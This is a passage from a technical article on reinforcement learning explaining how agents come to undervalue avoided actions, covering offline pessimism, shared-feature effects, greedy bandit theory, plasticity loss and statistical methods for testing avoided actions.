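Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, treats this permanence as an advantage. His algorithm, A-learning, permanently removes an action from the agent's options at the first aversive signal and stores no numbers. In his example, one action always gives +1 and another alternates between long runs of +5 and −10. A Q-learning agent with a constant step size keeps changing its estimate of the second action as the runs change, while A-learning removes that action at the first −10.

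In that example, the rejected action averages −2.5, so avoiding it is right by either standard. If the bad runs gave −1 instead, the action would average +2, twice as much as the alternative, but A-learning would still reject it if the −1 counted as aversive. Rejecting it makes sense for a task in which a single failure is unacceptable. For ordinary tasks, the abstract of *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

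Some offline methods are pessimistic by design about actions missing from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a family of standard algorithms is equivalent to assuming that every such action gives the lowest possible reward. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the action's value becomes −1/(1 − γ) = −100. If a critic gives all the missing actions nearly the same value, close to this limit, it has probably learned nothing about them.

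### What offline pessimism guarantees

The strongest theoretical case for pessimism concerns methods whose penalty depends on how uncertain each estimate is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, take the bonus that exploring agents add to uncertain estimates and subtract it instead. In a problem with a single situation, the main argument takes only a few steps. Suppose every estimate is within a margin Γ(a) of the truth, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of estimate minus margin. Then, for any other action a,

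value of chosen action ≥ its estimate − its margin ≥ estimate of a − Γ(a) ≥ value of a − 2Γ(a)

The agent therefore does at most 2Γ(a) worse than any action a. If the data cover the best action well, that action's margin is small and the agent does nearly as well as possible. Poor coverage of the other actions doesn't loosen the bound, because their margins don't appear in it. If the margins weren't subtracted, the agent could choose a rarely logged action because its average happened to be high, which Jin, Yang and Wang call "spurious correlation".

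They extend the result to problems with many steps without assuming that the dataset covers everything. For a class of problems with linear structure, they also prove that no method can beat theirs in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the problem's size and length. They therefore call the learned policy the "best effort" given the data.

The theorem guarantees the agent's performance, not the accuracy of its value estimates for uncovered actions. If the dataset has no good information about the best action, Γ is large for that action and the theorem gives no useful guarantee relative to it. The guarantee still holds relative to the actions the data cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high.

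Suppose the safe action in the running example has a known value of 0.5, and the risky action's logged average is 0.6. For rewards between −1 and 1, a standard 95% margin after *n* tries is about 2.7/√n, so the risky action's estimate minus this margin exceeds 0.5 only after about 740 tries. Until then, a pessimistic agent picks the safe action even though the risky action's logged average is higher. After 10,000 tries, the margin is 0.027, and the agent picks the risky action because its reduced estimate is 0.573. CQL with α = 0.1 still rejects the risky action if those 10,000 tries make up 1% of the log.

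Penalties based on uncertainty shrink as an action is tried more often, while penalties for departing from the logged behavior may not. Buckman and colleagues prove a guarantee for both kinds, but point out that the second kind may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximizes the return predicted from the data minus a penalty for departing from the logged policy, so the same concern applies if the penalty's weight, α, stays fixed.

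Even for a fixed dataset, more pessimism isn't always better. For penalties based on uncertainty, the bound by Buckman and colleagues includes a setting for penalty strength, between 0 and 1. Raising it reduces the possible harm from overestimates but increases the allowance for uncertainty about good policies. Buckman and colleagues write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes.

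### Milder and adaptive pessimism

Setting a floor for the value estimates can limit the damage. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that CQL's estimates can lie far below the true return of any valid policy, which wastes trials if the agent later continues training online. Its method stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the logged data.

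In the running example, a log with 1% risky choices has an average reward of 0.501. With μ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, solving the modified objective gives the risky action a value of exactly 0.501 instead of −4.3, while the safe action stays at 0.55. A greedy agent would still avoid the better action, but the gap has shrunk from about 4.85 to 0.05, so a few good results could now reverse the ranking.

Another approach is to replace CQL's one-step target with one that uses several steps of the logged episodes, as Kim and Oh (2026) do in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. This moves the estimates closer to the values of the policy that collected the data, which restrains the agent with less explicit penalty. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and consistently outperforms single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks.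 They also prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the one that collected the data. However, if that policy avoided the action, values close to its own contain little information about what the action could achieve.

*UNIQ* (2026) instead adapts how conservative its value estimates are through conformal calibration, which sets error margins from a model's observed errors on held-out data. These margins can be narrower where the critic has been accurate. They can't be checked for actions absent from the held-out data, so an action missing from the log still needs a direct trial.

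Strong pessimism can also backfire in language models. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version further against learned reward models. The more conservative the first stage, the more the later training raised the learned reward without a matching gain in correct answers to school mathematics problems. They conclude that conservatism should be calibrated rather than maximized. With only three levels, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment also measured exploitation of the reward models, not undervaluation.

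How much pessimism is reasonable also depends on whether experience after training can correct the policy. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's preference for conservatism to the assumption that it can't. A low estimate for an untested action is a sensible precaution under that assumption, but if the agent can still make some safe trials, the estimate may keep it from making the ones that would show whether the precaution was necessary.

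## Checking whether experience with other actions changes the estimate

If an agent computes its values from shared parameters, as neural networks do, experience with other actions can change its estimate of an avoided action even if it never tries that action again. The change can correct an undervaluation or make it worse. It can also erase a low estimate that was accurate.

### How an estimate moves without a trial

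In the simplest shared model, a list of numbers called features, φ, describes each action, and the action's estimated value is a weighted sum of its features. All actions use the same weights. When the agent takes action *a* and updates the weights, the estimate of another action *b* changes by

step size × error in the estimate of a × (φ(a) · φ(b))

The last factor is the overlap between the two lists. A table holds a separate value for each action, so the overlap is zero for any two different actions and the estimate for *b* does not change.

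Suppose the risky and safe actions have features of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, and both estimates start at 0. The first loss sets the risky estimate to −1 and lowers the safe one to −0.8. The agent then takes the safe action and learns that it gives 0.5. The safe estimate rises by 1.3, which raises the risky one by 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, to 0.04. The risky estimate stops there because the safe estimate has no error left. If the safe reward later drops to 0.3, the risky estimate falls to −0.12, although the risky action has not changed.

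Both changes in the estimate come from the similarity built into the features, and neither is evidence about the risky action itself. In this model, the risky estimate would stay below 0.5 for any overlap below 1, so a greedy agent would still avoid the better action.

The estimates of large networks change much more erratically. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studied DQN, a neural network that learns action values by Q-learning, and found that a single update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of all situations in a typical run on Atari video games. This varied the agents' actions enough that they could do without deliberate random choices. A network that makes no such choices may therefore still return to an avoided action, so counting the actual tries is more reliable than inferring them from the exploration schedule. An action whose estimate is far below the others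 probably benefits less, since a small shift won't make it the highest.

### When the values of other actions are enough

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* exactly when shared structure lets a greedy agent succeed. Their agent has a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function assigns a mean reward to every action. At each step the agent uses least squares to find the function that best fits its data, then takes the action with the highest mean reward under that function.

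An inferior action is self-identifiable if knowing its true mean reward is enough to show that it is inferior, because every function on the list that gives the action this mean ranks some other action higher. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior actions are. If it isn't, the list contains a decoy, which is a false function whose best action is actually inferior but has the same mean reward under the decoy as under the true function. An agent that keeps taking this action gets the mean reward that the decoy predicts, so its new data never contradict the decoy.

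The theorem is that greedy choice succeeds if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. In that case, whatever data the agent starts with, its expected loss after *t* steps is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t)

where T₀ is the number of initial tries, K is the number of actions, and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between the true function and any other on the list, at any action. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever. Its expected loss then grows in proportion to time.

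The proof of success considers an agent that repeats an inferior action. After enough tries, the action's average reward is within Γ/2 of its true mean, and functions that give it a different mean fit worse than the true function. The remaining candidate functions all rank another action higher, so the agent switches to another action. The proof of failure combines two independent events, each with positive probability. The first samples of the other actions land near the decoy's values, and the average reward for the decoy's action stays near its true mean from then on. Together, these events keep the agent choosing the decoy's action.

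In the running example, suppose the agent knows that the two means add up to 1.1. A safe mean of 0.5 then implies a risky mean of 0.6, which proves the safe action inferior. After one loss on the risky action and *n* safe rewards of 0.5, the least-squares estimate of the risky mean is

0.6 − 1.6/(n + 1)

This passes 0.55, half of the known sum, after 32 safe choices. The agent then goes back to the risky action without having tried it in the meantime.

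If the mean rewards of the two actions are independent, a reward function that gives the risky action 0.4 and the safe one 0.5 is a decoy. Repeatedly choosing the safe action cannot rule it out, so the agent can fail as described earlier for greedy agents without structure.

Self-identifiability doesn't require the agent to be able to work out every value. Suppose the agent knows that the better of the two actions is worth 0.6, but not which action that is. If the safe action averages 0.5, the agent can still infer that the safe action is the worse one, though it now needs 257 safe choices before the evidence outweighs the one bad loss. Reliably knowing the best achievable score can therefore be enough to make an agent return to an action it has abandoned.

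The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with K/Γ², so it can be extremely small. The true probability may be far higher, as in the running example, where it was found earlier to be 75%. Slivkins and colleagues also show that any algorithm does well on a self-identifiable problem if it stops taking actions that its data have already proved inferior, so when greedy choice succeeds, little of the success is due to the greedy rule itself.

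### Which structures leave decoys

Most commonly studied structures do leave decoys. In linear bandits, an action's mean is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the four actions are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The best action is (1, 1), worth 0.8, while (1, −1) is worth 0.4. Weights of 0.2 and −0.2 also give (1, −1) a value of 0.4, but make it the best action. An agent that settles on (1, −1) will keep seeing an average of 0.4, which is consistent with these false weights, so it has no reason to switch.

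Slivkins and colleagues found such decoys for almost all problems of three kinds: linear problems, problems where the mean is a polynomial in a single number, such as a price, and Lipschitz problems, where the agent knows only that similar actions have similar values. In a Lipschitz problem, the decoy keeps the value of one inferior action and lowers all the others as far as the similarity rule permits. Knowing that similar actions have similar values therefore isn't enough to correct a low estimate.

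Varied situations help more. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's test results, and the best action depends on it. The theorem still applies, with policies in place of actions. Its condition is then that an inferior policy's rewards across all situations are enough to prove it inferior. Linear problems meet this condition if each action's features vary, even very slightly, in every direction and independently of the other actions' features. Lipschitz problems usually don't meet it even when situations vary, because results in one region imply little about distant ones.

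Whether the actions share weights also matters. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the features and then added a little random noise to them. A greedy agent learned well with no initial data when all actions shared one set of weights. When each action had its own weights, the agent needed some initial samples of every action, though the number didn't grow with the length of the run. Without those samples, the agent's loss on some simple problems grows in proportion to time with constant probability. An avoided action is the harder case when it has its own weights, because results from other actions carry no information about those weights.

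*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that a greedy agent with two actions and separate weights for each can still do about as well as any algorithm in the long run if a condition called covariate diversity holds. The condition requires that the situations in which an action looks best vary in every direction, whatever the agent's current estimates. It fails if an action's value includes a constant term, because a low enough constant makes the action look worse in every situation. A penalty that lowers an action's estimate by the same amount everywhere is an example of this.

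Because it may be unclear in advance whether the situations vary enough, Bastani and colleagues also designed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy and uses its own data to test whether the estimates are converging as fast as they should. If an action hasn't received varied enough samples, the test fails and the algorithm switches to ordinary exploration. A person can also decide to discard the action at that point.

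### Shared features in a softmax policy

Sharing has a different effect on a policy that stores scores instead of values. If each score is a weighted sum of features, the average policy-gradient update changes the gap between the risky and safe scores at a rate of

0.1p(1 − p) × |φ(risky) − φ(safe)|²

where *p* is the probability of the risky action. In a table the squared distance is 2, which gives the 0.2p(1 − p) used earlier. For two feature lists of length 1 with an overlap of 0.9, it is only 0.2. Recovery from a probability of 1% to one half then takes about 5,410 units of time instead of 541. Similar features let a value estimate borrow from its neighbor, but they make it harder for a softmax policy to separate the two actions.

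When two actions have different features, the better one still becomes more likely to be chosen on average, but with three or more actions, the weights they share can permanently keep the learner from settling on the best one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly, yet from some starting points the learner never settles on the best action, even with exact gradients and at any learning rate.

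Each time the learner shifts from the worst action toward the middle one, it also lowers the best action's score relative to the worst, because of the features the actions share. Learning that the middle action beats the worst moves the weights in the direction (2, 5) − (2, 1) = (0, 4). The best action's features differ from the worst action's by (6, −1). The dot product of these two differences is −4, and the negative sign means that the best action's relative score falls.

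Researchers usually judge features by their approximation error, which measures how closely a weighted sum can match the true rewards. Lin and colleagues show that this error doesn't determine whether the learner succeeds. The learner fails in the example above even though the error is zero. In another pair of examples, both with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, the error is about 14. The learner always reaches the best action in one but can get stuck at 8 in the other. The only difference is that the two middle actions have swapped features.

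What matters more is order. In the successful example of that pair, some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. The swap makes this impossible. Correct order alone isn't sufficient, as the three-action example shows, so the convergence proof uses a stronger condition. For any action *i* that is better than both *j* and *k*,

(φ(i) − φ(j)) · (φ(best) − φ(k)) ≥ 0

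and the product must be strictly positive if *i* is the best action or if *j* and *k* are the same. If this holds and no two actions have equal means, the policy converges to the best action with certainty at any constant learning rate.

A table always meets the condition, so eventual recovery was certain there. For a real agent the condition is hard to check because it depends on the true order of the rewards, which is in doubt whenever someone suspects an undervaluation. The proof also covers only a single situation with fixed features, while a neural network's features change as it trains. Recovery can still take a very long time, as it can in a table.

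### When a network stops learning from new results

An agent may return to the avoided action and still fail to correct its estimate. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often become less able to learn from new data, a decline called loss of plasticity. If lost plasticity had the same effect as cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01, the estimate for the risky action in the running example would need 276 tries to recover instead of 27.

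*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, and therefore uses the agent's performance as an indirect measure of plasticity. For a particular avoided action, a developer can measure it more directly by training a copy of the network on invented high rewards for that action and counting the updates needed for the estimate to rise. If a freshly initialized network learns the same rewards much faster, the old network is part of the reason the estimate stays low.

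Noise in the environment may also affect plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with noise added to the observations and actions. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value updates did more damage than plasticity loss.

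*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO agents that draw continuous actions from a bell curve. It found that the width of the curve, which sets how random the actions are, significantly affects how much plasticity the agents lose. Developers choose this width for exploration, but it can also change how well the agent learns from what it finds.

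Even before an agent takes its first action, training on a fixed dataset can reduce its network's ability to learn. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes REFIT, which trains a newly initialized, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy before online learning begins. This restores the ability to learn, but the new network also learns to avoid the penalized action as the old policy did, so the agent still needs a reason to try it.

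### When a network forgets the penalty

A network's estimate for an action can also drift away from a correct low value. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. Once the agent avoids a harmful action, that action's bad results make up a shrinking share of the samples, and they eventually disappear if the buffer has limited size. Training on other actions keeps shifting the estimate, but the data no longer include bad results that would keep it low.

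Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The agent moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but it falls off if it goes too far. A DQN soon learned to turn back before the edge. With further training, it switched to always moving right, and it kept falling off occasionally. The rewards encourage this mistake because a straight line fitted to those on the safe part of the hill predicts the highest reward at the edge.

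Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. The agent subtracts this from its training target:

target = reward + highest estimate in the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The fear network has its own stores of dangerous and safe situations. The dangerous ones are the last few before each catastrophe, and the agent never discards them. Half of every training batch comes from each store, so catastrophes stay prominent in the data however rare they become.

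In Adventure Seeker, with a danger zone of 5 steps and λ = 40, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a warning of 5 steps often came too late, so Lipton and colleagues extended the zone to 20. Sampling the catastrophes more often in ordinary DQN training didn't help. On three Atari games, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than plain DQN, although on one, Seaquest, they lost lives about as often.

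Fear lowers the agent's reward if the best policy needs to pass through the danger zone. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network, Lipton and colleagues proved that the agent loses at most λε in average reward, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in the zone. With ε = 1%, the limit is 0.005 at the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 but 0.4 at λ = 40. The guarantee also depends on someone labeling the right events as catastrophes. As in worst-case learning, a mistaken label would be permanent.

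Later experiments found similar relapses. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent had mastered the game Pong, but its probability of taking a heavily penalized action still drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks under an unchanging rule that penalized tipping over a coffee mug. When the task switched from turning a faucet to pressing a button, an agent trained with CPO, a standard method for learning under safety limits, suddenly broke the rule more often. Violations rose again when the button task came back later in the sequence. This points to forgetting, although unfamiliar movements could explain the first increase.

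A second method, Safe EWC, subtracts the safety cost from the reward and resists changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It avoided these spikes but succeeded only 14% of the time on average, compared with 85% for CPO. Part of its safety may come from inactivity, since an arm that accomplishes little has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The trade-off was milder for a simulated running robot with a speed limit, where Safe EWC had fewer violations than CPO and earned slightly more reward. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting mainly the weights associated with safe behavior, without penalizing the reward, but this didn't prevent violations.

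A neural network's estimate for a penalized action can therefore stay low after the evidence no longer supports it, or rise while the action is still dangerous. If the action is harmful, developers shouldn't rely on the low estimate to prevent it. They can block the action with a rule outside the network, and they should keep logging the probability that the agent chooses it even after the agent appears to have learned to avoid it, especially when the task changes.

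## Testing the avoided action directly

If nothing in an agent's own behavior will correct a low estimate, someone can make the agent take the action and record what happens. A direct test has four steps:

1. List the actions that have low estimates and few or old trials. Put first the ones the agent will have many more chances to take.
2. Choose a number of trials in advance, and make a frozen copy of the agent take the action that many times, in a simulator or from saved states where possible.
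3. Compare the average return with the critic's estimate.
4. Compare the same average with the value of what the agent does now.

The copy has to be frozen because further learning could change the action's value during the test.

The last two steps test different things, because an undervalued action can still be worse than the safe one. For example, an action estimated at −1 may actually be worth 0.2, while the safe action is worth 0.5.

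### How many trials to run

In the running example, a few trials are enough to show that the estimate of −1 is wrong. No reward is below −1, so the average could be −1 only if the action always lost, and a single win disproves the estimate. Three trials have a 99.2% chance of including at least one win. If a constant step size had left the estimate at −0.1, about a dozen trials would be enough.

It takes far more trials to show that the risky action, worth 0.6, beats a known 0.5. The usual formula is

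n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ / gap]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the action is worth exactly 0.5, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. With σ = 0.8 and a gap of 0.1, *n* is 396. (Rewards would vary a little more if the action were worth only 0.5, and allowing for that raises *n* to about 440.) Half the gap needs four times the trials. If the current action's value were also unknown and equally noisy, the test would need about 800 trials of each.

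The average should leave out the old results, which probably include some bad luck. Ten new trials have an expected average of 0.6, but including the original −1 lowers it to 0.45, which would rank the better action below the safe one.

Stopping as soon as the results look good creates the opposite error. If the risky action were worth only 0.4 and a tester kept going until its average rose above 0.5, the average would eventually do so in 88% of tests, usually on the first try. Shin and colleagues show that alternating between two actions doesn't prevent this. If the tester stops once one action leads by enough, that action's average is too high in expectation and the other's is too low. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can use always-valid confidence intervals, which *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) reviews. These are wider than ordinary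 intervals, but they hold at every step simultaneously, so they also hold at whatever step the tester stops.

### Restarting from saved states

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a global simulator from a local one, which can return only to situations the agent has already visited. A local simulator is often enough to test an avoided action, because the agent may still reach situations where it could take that action. The tester can also run the avoided action and the one the agent prefers from the same saved state and subtract the returns, so that differences between situations don't affect the comparison. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that most training algorithms don't use such restarts, although simulators are widely used in the field.

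Language models are especially easy to restart, because feeding the existing text back into the model restores the situation exactly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to check the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. It estimated the chance of success from each reasoning step by running 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, the standard measure of fit, but for most of training it did barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Averaging the results of a handful of continuations identified the best step reliably. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that a critic ranks an avoided action correctly.

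Long continuations take a lot of compute, so testers may want to cut them short. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, put online in 2025) did this for backgammon by playing each candidate move forward a few steps and then using a neural network's estimate of the position reached. In one setting, with 11 steps, this cut the average loss per move to less than a third of the network's own. The shortcut is riskier when the test is meant to check the critic, because the critic may also undervalue the situations that follow the avoided action, and a short continuation would then bring the same error back into the test.

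### When the follow-up has to change

Forcing the agent to take the avoided action once and then follow its current policy measures the action's value under that policy. Suppose the risky action leads to a second choice, where the current policy earns a total reward of 0.3 on average and a different choice would earn 0.9. The test would return 0.3, which is below the safe action's 0.5. This value is correct for the current policy, but the test misses the better plan, which requires changing both choices at once.

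*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in language-model agents that repair faults in an emulated computer network. The network is simple enough that the researchers could calculate exactly how many repairs it still needed after every command. For one mid-ranked agent, they took 102 commands that had changed this number, 83 that lowered it and 19 that raised it. They restarted the agent four times from the state before each command and four times from the state after it, and compared how often it finished the repair.

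There was no difference for 75 of the 102 commands. These were all 19 harmful commands and 56 of the 83 useful ones, which therefore appeared worthless. In 85 of the 102 starting states the agent failed every time, and one good step doesn't change the outcome if the agent can't complete the job. Four continuations is also a small sample, with a standard error of up to 0.25, but Labarta and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to outcomes that were already close to settled.

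An avoided action may be valuable only if the agent learns what to do after it. To test for this, the tester can let a copy of the agent practice from the situation just after the forced action, then freeze the copy and run new trials. The tester should allow the same amount of practice after the current action so that the comparison is fair. Trying every sequence of actions is practical only for short sequences, since four possible actions over five steps already give 1,024 sequences. The highest-scoring of many sequences also tends to score well partly by luck, so the tester needs to run new trials of it.

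### Correcting an existing log

New trials may be unnecessary if the agent sometimes took the action anyway. Inverse-probability weighting is the standard way to correct the low bias of the action's plain average. If e(t) is the probability with which the agent was going to pick the action at step *t*, and the log covers T steps, then

estimate = (1/T) × Σ R(t) / e(t)

where the sum runs over the steps on which the agent took the action. An action with a probability of 5% turns up on about one step in 20, and each of its rewards counts 20 times. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain why this removes the bias. The formula divides by the total number of steps, which luck can't change, whereas a plain average divides by the number of tries, which it can.

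The agent must have a nonzero probability of choosing the avoided action, a coverage condition that *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls positivity or full support. A greedy agent's log fails this condition. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the usual repairs, such as trimming, typically change the question or support no claim about the part the log doesn't cover.

Developers also need to know how likely the agent was to take the risky action. Suppose the probability was 1%, but the log records 2%. The weighted estimate is then 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the risky action appears worse than the safe one even though it is better. Developers should therefore store the probability when the agent chooses.

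Small probabilities make the estimate very noisy. Every reward in the running example is +1 or −1, so the variance per step is 1/e − 0.36 if the probability *e* stays constant. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes both the basic estimator and an augmented version, which reduces the noise by starting from a guess *m* of the action's value. Each step contributes m + (R − m)/e if the agent took the action and *m* otherwise. The guess can be badly wrong without biasing the result, provided it uses only earlier data. The table gives the standard error after 10,000 steps.

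| Probability of the risky action | Basic weighting | Augmented, guess 0.6 | Augmented, guess −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| 0.1% | 0.316 | 0.253 | 0.565 |

The 400-trial test has a standard error of 0.04, which even 10,000 steps at 5% only roughly match. If the tester uses the frozen estimate as the guess, the result is still right on average but noisier than with no guess (last column).

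Testing is easier if the agent makes a fixed share of its choices at random and the log marks them, because the tester can average the rewards from those choices alone. This average is unbiased because lucky or unlucky rewards don't change how many random choices the agent makes. When 5% of choices are random, the average is about as precise as the augmented estimate with a good guess.

Estimating the action's value under a different follow-up policy requires multiplying the weights of successive choices. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) bounds the product by a power of one over the smallest action probability. If that probability is 5%, a single reward can count up to 20 times after one weighted choice and up to 8,000 times after three. Logged data are therefore much better for estimating the action's value under the old policy than under a new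 one.

Ordinary confidence intervals can fail even when the weighted estimate is unbiased. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, an experiment picks two equally good actions at random for the first half and then gives 90% of the choices to whichever looks better. An action that was lucky early gets many more tries and a precise estimate, while an unlucky one gets few tries and large weights. The estimate's errors are a mixture of these two cases, so they don't follow the normal distribution that ordinary intervals assume. Hadad and colleagues fix this by giving less influence to the steps on which the action was unlikely, which adds a small bias that disappears in long logs. In an example from Bibaut and Kallus, the random phase is short compared with the whole log, and the agent then keeps trying both actions at fixed rates. The plain average gives valid intervals in that case, and the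 weighted one doesn't.

Nie and colleagues tested two other corrections that must be in place while the agent collects its data. The first takes two samples at each choice, uses only the first sample to guide later choices, and averages the second. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but it leaves out half the samples, and in their short experiments its mean squared error was 1% to 35% larger than the plain average's. The second correction, inverse-probability weighting, did much worse in those experiments, with 2.4 to 4 times the plain average's error.

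Their other method estimates the true values by finding those that make the recorded rewards most likely, given the agent's choices. It requires knowing the exact choice rule and adding some noise to those choices. For greedy agents with two actions and 1,000 steps, it removed practically all of the bias and more than 99% of the squared error. Much of this improvement probably comes from the noise itself. At the noise level they used, an agent with accurate estimates would take the worse action about 44% of the time, so it would hardly be avoiding that action.

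Logs from UCB1 need separate treatment because UCB1 makes no random choices, so there are no probabilities to divide by. Wang and colleagues, who measured the bias of such logs, propose adding

(σ / √(2 ln T)) × (1 − 1/k)

to the test statistic, where *k* is the number of actions tied for best. Without it, a test of whether an action is worth more than a stated value is too cautious. In their example with three tied actions and 1,000 steps, the false-alarm rate would be about 3.2% instead of 5%. They prove the correction only for tied-best actions with normally distributed rewards, and it requires knowing σ and *k*. For an action that UCB1 has mostly avoided, more trials help more than this correction. By their formula, UCB1 tries an action that is worse by 0.5 only about 110 times in a million steps.

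### Weighing the cost

Live trials cost reward if the action turns out to be bad. Let P be the probability that the action is better than the current choice by *g* per use, and suppose that otherwise it is worse by *d*. With N choices left and *n* trials, the test is worth running if

P × g × [n + 0.8 × (N − n)] > (1 − P) × d × n

The 0.8 is the chance that the test detects a better action. The rule leaves out the small chance of adopting a bad one.

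Suppose N is 10,000, and the tester gives the risky action a 10% chance of being worth 0.6 and a 90% chance of being worth −0.6. A test of 400 trials has an expected gain of 81 and an expected loss of 396, so it isn't worth running in one block. But the tester can start with ten trials and continue only if at least five are wins. The action passes this screen 99% of the time if it is good and 3% of the time if it is bad. The expected loss falls to about 23 while the gain hardly changes, so the test becomes worth running. Screening works because very bad actions can be detected quickly, and slightly bad ones lose little per trial.

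Computing time limits how many actions can be tested in a simulator. Labarta and colleagues ran 618 continuations per hour on one processor when they restarted late in an episode, but only about 18 when they restarted in the first three turns. They estimated that testing every action of their ten agents this way would take 6,000 processor-hours, which is a good reason to begin with a short list of actions.

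The rule fails if a trial can permanently end the run. Suppose each trial of the risky action has a probability *r* of ending it, which forfeits 0.5 for each of the *N* remaining choices. A test of 400 trials then loses about 400 × *r* × 0.5 × *N* in expectation. If the action has an even chance of being otherwise better by 0.1, the expected gain is about 0.04 × *N*. Both scale with *N*, so a longer future doesn't help, and the test is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 1 in 5,000. Even this threshold is too high, because an agent that adopted the action would face the same risk at every later use.

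Trials are also a poor way to establish that *r* is so small. After 400 trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still about 0.75%, and lowering the limit to 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 such trials. If the worst plausible outcome is irreversible or would be unacceptable even once, the tester should rule out live trials, however good the average outcome might be.

*Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting conditions, so that people don't have to reset it by hand. If such a policy can't recover from the state the penalized action leads to, that is a reason to keep the test in a simulator. The simulator must reproduce whatever caused the original penalty. For example, if a robot was penalized because it slipped while running on a wet floor, a simulator with only dry floors would make running appear safe.

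## Starting with optimistic estimates

A forced test corrects a low estimate after it has formed. A designer can also make such an error less likely by starting every estimate higher than any action can earn. This optimism makes even a greedy agent explore.

### How a high start makes a greedy agent explore

Suppose both estimates in the running example start at 2 and the step size is 0.1. No reward exceeds 1, so each early try lowers the estimate of the action taken, and the other action soon has the higher estimate. The agent therefore tries both actions repeatedly without choosing at random. If the estimates started at 0 instead, an agent that took the safe action first would raise that action's estimate to 0.05 and never try the risky one.

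After *n* losses in a row, the risky action's estimate is

−1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ

The risky action's estimate is 0.594 after six losses and 0.435 after seven. It therefore takes seven straight losses to bring the estimate below the safe action's 0.5, and the chance of starting that way is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. With six losses, the agent switches to the safe action only temporarily. The safe action's estimate is also falling from 2, and the agent returns to the risky action once that estimate drops below 0.594, after 27 safe choices.

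A higher starting estimate gives more protection, but it also makes the agent try bad actions more times. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical third action that always gives −0.5, which is 1 less per try than the safe action.

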